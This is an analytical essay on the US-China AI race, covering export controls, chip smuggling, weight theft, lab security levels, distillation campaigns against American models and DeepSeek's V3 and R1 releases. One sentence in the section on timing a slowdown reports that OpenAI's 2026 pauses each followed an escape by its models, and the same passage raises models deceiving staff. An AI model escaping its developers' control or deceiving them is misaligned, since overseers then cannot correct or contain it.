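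A lead in computing power lasts through a slowdown better than a lead in models does. If American companies stop training for three months, Chinese models may catch up, but the owners of the American chips will still have them and can use them for safety research during the pause and for faster progress afterwards. But a country cannot rely on this if its rival may do something irreversible as soon as it catches up.

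### What spending it would require

The government would need to know how large the lead is. In late 2026, estimates of the lead in models range from under two months to about a year, depending on the test and on what companies are hiding. Estimates of compute are uncertain too. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high figures for smuggling corresponds to three to six months of lead under the compute rule.

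This uncertainty greatly reduces how much of the lead anyone can safely spend. If the best estimate is nine months, but the lead could be as short as three, a government that wants to keep two months in reserve can safely spend only one. The best estimate alone would suggest seven. Better measurement might therefore free more time for safety work than another round of export controls would.

American companies would also have to avoid using the lead to compete with each other, since a company that slows down alone mostly loses ground to its American rivals. A law binding every frontier developer would solve this, as would an agreement between the companies that the government protected from antitrust suits. *AI 2027* relies on the government to pool compute. That is at least conceivable, because Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71% of the world's AI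 compute. But concentrating it in one project would give whoever ran it enormous power.

Choosing when to slow down is harder still. If a slowdown comes too early, researchers get more time with models from which they can learn little about dangerous ones. If it comes too late, AI may already be doing most of the research, and staff may be unable to tell whether a model is deceiving them. A sensible trigger would be something evaluators can measure inside a company, such as how much AI speeds up its research. So far, companies have mostly paused after accidents. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 each followed an escape by its models, which suggests that companies will recognise a dangerous moment only after something has gone wrong.

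Someone has to end the slowdown before the lead is gone. A conditional rule could allow full speed again when the best Chinese model comes within a certain number of months. The rule would have to rely on several tests over several months, because one based only on Kimi K3.1 Pro's high ranking in October would have ended a slowdown weeks before the next American release restored the gap. Waiting for better evidence means keeping more of the lead in reserve. The calculation also fails if someone steals the American model weights, because that can eliminate a lead in models overnight.

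Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a little of the lead with every new generation of models, whether or not the moment was critical. A one-year halt would use up more than even a nine-month lead, so it would require a larger lead in models than the controls have so far produced.

### Self-sufficiency, cooperation and unspent leads

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to make its own chips, which would leave it with a permanently stronger industry after the American advantage has ended. Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The Institute for Progress cites a forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei at the end of 2026 as at the beginning.

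China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway, and it barred its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 just when Washington had agreed to allow its sale. The controls on chipmaking equipment also make self-sufficiency harder to reach. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that sales of three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

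The strength of this objection depends on when the critical stage comes. If AI takes over AI research in the next few years, China will not be able to make enough chips in time to replace those the controls keep out. If it happens in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped China build a chip industry that no longer needs American technology, and there may be no lead in computing power left to use for safety.

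The controls may also make China less willing to agree to limits on AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the Chinese commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as proof that America seeks technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei is trying to slow China down while admitting that pacing will eventually require its cooperation. This tension is real, because a lead gives the leader only months, after which the world still needs either an agreement or a method of making AI safe that everyone uses.

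Chip controls could help secure an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits it could verify, but Beijing would have to believe the offer. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, responded to the November rule by saying that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Every chip sold under such a deal would also reduce the margin available for safety work, so the United States cannot count the same advantage as both a reserve for that work and something to trade.

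The best-supported objection is that nobody with a lead uses it to slow down for safety. American models have been ahead by an average of about seven months since 2023, but the leading companies did not visibly slow down for safety until 2026, and then only for weeks at a time. Trump cited the lead as a reason not to slow down when he called off the May signing, and again in the autumn when he said that the United States would not put on the brakes. If leaders want to race when the lead is small because they might lose it, and also when it is large because they are winning, tighter export controls will not produce any safety work.

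But the first evidence against this objection also came in 2026, when the head of a leading laboratory proposed a slowdown and tied its length to the size of the lead. A promise to use the lead for safety later is still weak, because the people who make it will face the same pressure then. Congress could strengthen the promise by writing into law in advance what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last and how large the lead must be.

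### Opposing safety rules while selling chips

Astral Codex Ten accuses some opponents of safety rules of inconsistency, because they say that America must not lose any of its lead to testing but also favour selling China the chips that the lead depends on. Its main example is Sacks, who opposed safety regulation while working to loosen export controls and questioned whether selling chips abroad harms the United States.

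According to Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the Trump administration argues that selling H200 chips to China would increase American chipmakers' market share and preserve the hardware lead, because the best chips would stay at home. Officials have long argued that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. Sales might also take customers from Huawei and so slow its development. Some supporters of sales also argue that a very large American lead could frighten China into making chips its first priority.

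The evidence is currently against most of these reasons. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's compute without displacing many Chinese ones. The H200 is old by American standards, but it has about a third more processing power than the Huawei 910C, China's best chip when Trump approved the sales. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers could use H200s to match the best American training clusters for about 50% more money. When factories are at full capacity, making H200s for China also uses memory and packaging that could have gone into Blackwells for American companies. Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend allowing some sales but limiting their number to protect America's advantage in total compute.

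Someone can support selling chips to China and oppose a testing law without contradiction. They may think the race is about whose technology the world uses, and that selling chips helps America win it, but on that view a testing law that delays frontier progress by a few days hardly matters. They may also oppose a light testing law because it could grow into a licensing system, a prediction that has nothing to do with chips. It is hard to defend measuring the race in months of frontier lead when discussing testing and in market share when discussing chip sales. The argument that shortages make Chinese engineers more resourceful has a similar problem, since by the same logic America should welcome strict safety rules at home.

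The charge does not apply to everyone who uses the China argument, and it does not refute the argument. Even the administration was divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). A senator who wants to stop all chip sales and also opposes a testing law is consistent, but has to explain why a lead of three to six days is worth more than the tests.

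## What China gains from weak security at American laboratories

Chinese developers can benefit from American advances without buying American chips. They can steal a model's weights or training methods, train their own models on its answers, hire people who worked on it, read published research or download open-weight models. The argument against restraint assumes that America keeps what it gains by going faster, which is only partly true if China can copy the results.

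| Channel | What China gets | Time it could save | Compute it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A finished model | The whole gap, until America trains a better model | Enough to run the model |
| Stolen methods and code | A better way to train its own models | About five months for a year's worth of secret methods | Enough to train models |
| Distillation | Part of a stronger model's ability | Unknown, perhaps several months | Less than it would need without copying |
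| Staff who change jobs | Know-how | Weeks to years, depending on the idea | Enough to train models |
| Published research | Methods that everyone can use | Little relative to America, which can read it too | Enough to train models |
| Open-weight models | A finished model, usually behind the frontier | None at present for China's best developers | Enough to run the model |

### What each channel is worth

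Stealing a model's weights saves the most time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explained that a thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. If American companies' unreleased models are six and a half months ahead of China's, stealing one would save a Chinese laboratory that much time. However, China could run far fewer copies of it because it has only about a ninth of America's compute. The stolen model would also fall behind as soon as American companies trained a better one.

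Stolen methods do not give a developer a working model, but they can improve every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, cite estimates that better methods make compute about three times as productive each year, while the compute that developers use to train frontier models grows about fivefold. On those figures, methods account for

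log10 3 ÷ (log10 3 + log10 5) ≈ 41%

of progress. A developer that obtained a full year's worth of secret methods would save about five months. It would save less if it had already found some of them itself, and very little if it lacked the chips, data and engineers to use them.

Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. A researcher can give away an important idea in a short conversation. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak adversaries could easily get information through people. Employees also take their knowledge with them when they legally change jobs. Ideas can stay valuable for years, though some lose their value within weeks because other laboratories discover them.

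Published research speeds up AI development in both countries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. In that sample, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, so American developers also have plenty of Chinese work to read. Open-weight releases currently help America more than China, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo.

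Distillation is the most common form of copying for which there is good evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced chips.

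Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan that relies on smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap with the United States at one to two years, when it might otherwise be four or five. Scott Alexander drew this mostly from private conversations, and the benchmarks already suggest a shorter gap, so these figures only roughly indicate how much copying might help China.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

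RAND's 2024 report introduced five security levels after interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level is defined by the attackers a laboratory at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Good security throughout the company and few copies of the weights |
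| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Strict limits on access and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Protection built into the hardware and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when in production use, and eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a detailed standard for reaching that level, and it is meant to let companies do so without losing too much productivity.

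The laboratories are well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a security researcher estimated that most were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Both are outside estimates, because companies do not publish their security levels. If the estimates are right, American laboratories can probably keep out criminals but not a determined effort by Chinese intelligence.

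The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top security levels. Some thought SL3 measures might be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. So it is uncertain how much safer moving from SL3 to SL4 would make a laboratory, though the move would be expensive.

### Proven theft and alleged copying

The clearest proven case is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took thousands of pages of confidential information for China's benefit. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the documents described AI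 chip technology and that he took them to build a start-up in China.

On 1 September a judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The case shows that an insider could take valuable secrets out of a leading American company. It did not involve model weights, and the verdict does not establish whether the documents helped any Chinese developer catch up.

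The distillation cases are allegations, though some are detailed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, Just Security reported. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

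Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude in 2026 | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
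| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These totals may overstate how many new answers the companies collected for training. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them together could count some exchanges twice.

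The US government has made similar accusations. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models but said the copies did not match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

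China's embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters. The Chinese commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times.

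Papers by some Chinese developers' own researchers show that they have trained on American models' answers. Claims about the scale of the covert campaigns rely mainly on statements by Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic has the best view of its own traffic, but it also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. It is debatable whether covert distillation counts as theft, since it breaks American companies' terms of use but distillation is not illegal in itself. Export controls do not cover it either (Fortune, 2026). None of these allegations involves stolen weights.

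### Why a faster frontier can arm a rival

If China can steal the best American model, training a better one also improves what China can steal. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and could extend their lead to nine months by racing. If China stole their best weights, the lead in models would fall to zero whether or not they had raced, but racing would have given China a model nine months ahead of its own instead of six.

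Racing could even shorten the expected lead if it left companies less time for security. To use invented probabilities, a six-month lead with a 20% chance of theft gives an expected lead of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months. If racing extended the lead to nine months but raised the chance of theft to 50%, the expected lead would fall to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 months. If a company raced without neglecting security and the risk stayed at 20%, its expected lead would rise to 7.2 months.

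Proponents of racing can reply that a stolen model is a one-off gain for China, while America keeps its chips, its researchers and its ability to train the next model. This reply is good if the critical stage of AI is years away, but weaker if the stolen model can do most AI research itself, since China could then use it to build a successor. China could also remove the model's safeguards and so gain dangerous abilities earlier than it would have through its own research.

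A halt stops America from producing better model weights for China to steal, but it does not protect existing ones. Matheny's best argument for a pause in 2023 was that laboratories could use the time to secure their models, but this works only if they use the time that way. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November, it gave better security as one of its reasons.

### What happens to a fast follower when the leader slows down

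If part of China's progress comes from copying, a slower American frontier also slows China. Suppose that each country normally makes a month of progress every month, and that half of China's depends on new American advances. If American progress stops for two months, China makes only one month of progress, so the lead shrinks by one month instead of two. In general,

lead lost = American progress given up × (1 − d)

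where d is the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American advances.

| Value of d | Testing law that costs 3 days | Wait that costs 4 months | Halt that costs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Less than 1 day | 0.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 1.5 days | 2 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 2.4 days | 3.2 months | 9.6 months |
| 0% | 3 days | 4 months | 12 months |

At 50%, a year-long halt would still wipe out a three-month lead, but it would leave three months of a nine-month one.

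This formula underestimates how much lead a short pause would lose, because Chinese developers could go on learning from American advances that they had not yet absorbed. A more realistic version makes copying depend on the size of the gap. If China makes half a month of progress each month through its own work, plus a twelfth of the gap through copying, a six-month gap again gives it one month of progress per month. A two-month American halt would then shrink the lead by about 1.8 months, since there would still be plenty to copy. However, the smaller gap would slow China's copying afterwards, and after a year at normal speed the lead would have recovered to about 5.3 months. If the halt continued, the lead would disappear after a little over eight months.

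Which version is closer to the truth depends on how fast China copies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that Chinese developers collect a new model's answers with little delay, although learning new methods and training on the answers take longer.

The effect of restraint also depends on its type. During a halt that left existing models on sale, Chinese developers could continue to distil them. A wait before public release would delay distillation of new models. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its most advanced Mythos models, which are not open to the public. A 30-day wait might therefore reduce the lead in public models by less than 30 days.

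As China's own research improves, this advantage of restraint may disappear. If Chinese ideas replace copied ones, d falls, and a month of restraint shortens America's lead by closer to a full month. If China adds its own ideas to what it copies, it gains on America even without restraint. For example, if China made 0.8 months of progress each month through its own work and half a month through copying, it would erase a nine-month lead in two and a half years with America at full speed. Under the simple formula's assumptions, a two-month American halt would still shorten the lead by one month more than carrying on would, but America would have less and less lead to lose.

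Nobody has published a good estimate of d. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China is closing the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

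Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the same month, too soon for the safeguards to have had much effect on it. If other American companies introduce similar safeguards, the size of the gap between American and Chinese models during 2027 should give better evidence of how much copying matters.

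American officials who attribute China's progress mainly to distillation cannot also assume that China would continue at full speed during an American pause. Opponents of restraint can avoid this contradiction by arguing that Chinese developers succeed mostly through their own work, but they must then accept that stopping distillation would do less to protect the American lead.

### Whether security rules slow research

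Better security could preserve America's lead even if it slowed American developers considerably. In the example where half of China's progress depends on America's, measures that blocked a fifth of the copying would leave the lead unchanged if they slowed American research by about 17%. If they blocked all copying without slowing American research, the lead would grow by half a month every month, and two months at full speed would make up for a two-month halt.

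Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the first two security levels for protecting methods mostly follow good industry practice, and that companies could probably reach the third without much change to how they work. The top two levels might require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would make it harder for researchers to exchange ideas, which is one way they find better methods.

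Protecting weights interferes less with daily work, because most employees can use a model without being able to copy its weights. Even so, RAND wrote in 2024 that SL4 would reduce productivity significantly more than the levels below it. Some of its experts thought that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered that limit unnecessary or impractical. OpenAI's complaint about the cost and delays of its new security requirements suggests that the burden can be substantial. There is no reliable estimate of how many months SL4 would delay a frontier company.

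Anthropic said that its new safeguards against distillation could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, although some customers had to update their software. If that figure holds up, blocking distillation is a far less burdensome way to protect the lead than the strictest measures against espionage.

Safety laws can also protect America's lead. Alexander calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity law in force because it makes developers report how they protect unreleased weights. He also points out that securing a data centre against spies helps contain a dangerous AI. The law does not require any particular security level, so a company could comply and still be vulnerable to Chinese intelligence. But the delay it causes American developers is very small. If it is three days and a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead, reducing the chance of theft by just over one percentage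 point would make up for the delay. With a three-month lead, the reduction would have to be about three points.

Anthropic's experience with Zhipu shows that a safeguard against misuse can also hinder copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model. Fable's safeguards against dangerous cyber requests made its answers less useful, so Zhipu gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic said Zhipu's employees chose these because they considered their safeguards weaker. A law that set a minimum standard for every American developer would make it harder for Chinese companies to switch to the one with the weakest protection.

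## The DeepSeek releases of 2025 as a test of the argument

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model that was about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's best, and let anyone download it. Some commentators concluded that America could no longer risk slowing down, while others concluded that regulation had never been the deciding factor. Almost two years of later releases make it possible to check who was right.

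### From V3 to V3.2

DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024. R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering, followed on 20 January 2025. NBC DFW (2025) reported that within a week DeepSeek's app topped Apple's App Store and American markets were in turmoil. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

Investors apparently feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed few of them. In an essay that same week, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price baffling and argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the savings on training better models. He was right about demand for chips, which has kept growing fast.

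DeepSeek updated V3 in March and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 on 1 December. DeepSeek (2025) advertised V3.2 as performing at the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. None of these releases caused nearly as much alarm as R1 had in January.

### Why training was cheap

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Much of each layer consists of many small networks called experts. A router scores them for every token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores, while a few shared experts process every token. If the router chose some experts too often, others would go unused. To prevent this, DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raised those of underused ones.

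Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, uses a standard approximation for the work that training takes:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many.

Google had used this idea for translation in 2020, and Mixtral, a French open-weight model, had used it in January 2024. DeepSeek had described its own version that same month, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's design did not appear suddenly.

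DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit. The shorter numbers take half the memory and the chip can multiply them faster, but rounding errors can spoil the training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company was the first to show that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model. DeepSeek's engineers also arranged the work so that chips could keep calculating while they exchanged data.

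For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a computer can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an experimental version, R1-Zero, started from V3's pretrained weights and wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code against test cases. It then scored each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

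If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn one point each, a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. Nobody has to write out solutions for the model to imitate, and the comparison within the group replaces a second large model that would otherwise predict each answer's score.

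R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1, which also learned from written examples, reached 79.8%, compared with the 79.2% OpenAI had reported for its o1 model. R1 was much weaker than o1 at recalling facts, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0% on one test.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous figure comes from a table in the V3 report. DeepSeek counted the hours its chips had run and multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The R1 paper gives a similar account.

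| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 in total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1, starting from V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of V3, although people often quote it as the cost of R1. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. V3's figures for operations and chip hours are consistent, since dividing its 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the pretraining hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, well within what an H800 can do. Amodei points out that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of training tokens.

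The V3 report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. The total also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an internal R1-series model, and the 5,000 hours of later training do not include making that model. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that a new model needs. If that was true of V3, the computing for the whole project would have cost at least $28 million.

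DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips but reportedly owned about 50,000 of the same generation. Amodei estimated that these cost about $1 billion and that the largest American companies had only two or three times as many. By November 2026 DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion), according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. It would not need that much if it could stay near the frontier for $6 million a model.

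Even so, V3 took little compute to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on Llama 3.1, 11 times as many as V3 took, for a model that performed no better.

### Five readings of the same event

Each of the readings below implied something about what would happen next.

| Reading | What it led people to expect |
|---|---|
| China has caught up, so America cannot afford any rule | Chinese models level with the best American ones, or ahead |
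| Export controls have failed | Chinese developers that keep pace despite having fewer chips |
| The controls have not taken full effect | American companies making the same savings, and Chinese ones running short of chips |
| Regulation does not decide the race | Other Chinese companies succeeding under the same rules |
| DeepSeek copied American models | A company that stays behind the models it copies |

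They are not all rivals. DeepSeek could have copied some of its data, economised brilliantly and still suffered from a lack of chips.

### Whether China had caught up

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost all of them. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The test was hardly disinterested, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary announced that American AI dominates.

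CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's next major model, V4, is more convincing because the centre chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and explained how it combined them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the frontier and at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek had claimed GPT-5's level for V3.2 almost five months before V4 came out.

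The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for V4 suggested a lag of only about two months. DeepSeek's technical report acknowledged a lag of three to six months, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt larger. The gap depended heavily on whether the tests were public. V4 scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI had kept secret, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, which means it would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

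In January 2025, Amodei had described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older. By that comparison, DeepSeek had closed little or none of the gap in 16 months. R1, which lagged by about four months, had been an exception.

DeepSeek is no longer clearly the leading Chinese developer either. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash, which it said beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on several benchmarks and Anthropic's Opus 5 on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). The company said an October update scored higher and gave shorter answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). But the best Chinese model in early December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind on the index that Raschka uses. The alarm of 2025 looks more reasonable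 given that figure than given CAISI's, though China was still behind.

People worried about market share had better grounds. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Price cannot explain all of this growth, because CAISI found at the time that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than V3.1. V4, however, cost less than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

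Even if China had caught up completely, it would not follow that every rule would set America back too far, since a testing law would put the country only days behind an equal rival.

### What happened to the chip shortage

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, since engineers with too few chips had learned to use them better. Amodei replied that V3 was not evidence of this, because DeepSeek had plenty of chips, many bought before Washington banned them, and V3's low cost was roughly what anyone should have expected.

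Amodei guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. V3 came out about a year after American companies had developed the models it resembled, and he judged it worse than them by an amount worth another factor of two, so an eightfold saving would have been normal. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $40 million, an eightfold saving would put V3 at $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported.

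Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1, which was only five months older, gives a quite different answer. The same trend predicts a 1.8-fold saving over five months, and DeepSeek achieved an 11-fold saving. Llama 3.1 was an expensive baseline because it used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. But nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost, so V3 may have been further ahead of the trend than Amodei allowed. Astral Codex Ten goes further than Amodei and attributes most claims of superior Chinese efficiency to mistakes in counting chips.

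DeepSeek has repeatedly complained about compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more. This admission is good evidence because a developer has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, although a chip shortage is also a flattering excuse.

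V4 came out on 24 April 2026, 16 months after V3. A lack of chips would explain the long wait, but so would ordinary trouble with a new design. Chip supply more clearly limited access after the launch. DeepSeek admitted that it did not have enough chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, as Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The full release followed in August.

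Chinese chips have filled only part of the gap. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but estimates that it takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's best for training. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 on Huawei hardware, according to 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a Taiwanese news page. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to rely on Nvidia for their most important training.

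Chinese AI companies have apparently obtained chips they were not supposed to have. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells. DeepSeek's report on V4 does not name the chips, though its report on V3 did. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that the weights of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group carry traces of Blackwell chips. The traces do not prove smuggling, since a company could have rented the chips abroad.

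So the controls have not failed entirely, since shortages still matter, but they leak, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips rather than Nvidia's. Cunningham considers this technically feasible, but LongCat performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

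Amodei's reading has held up best, though not in every respect. He expected rising costs to quickly end the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models, but nearly two years later Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek are all still building them. He also thought the controls could leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models in 2026 or 2027. Chinese models instead lag by three to eight months, though chips leaking past the controls may be part of the reason.

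### Whether regulation mattered

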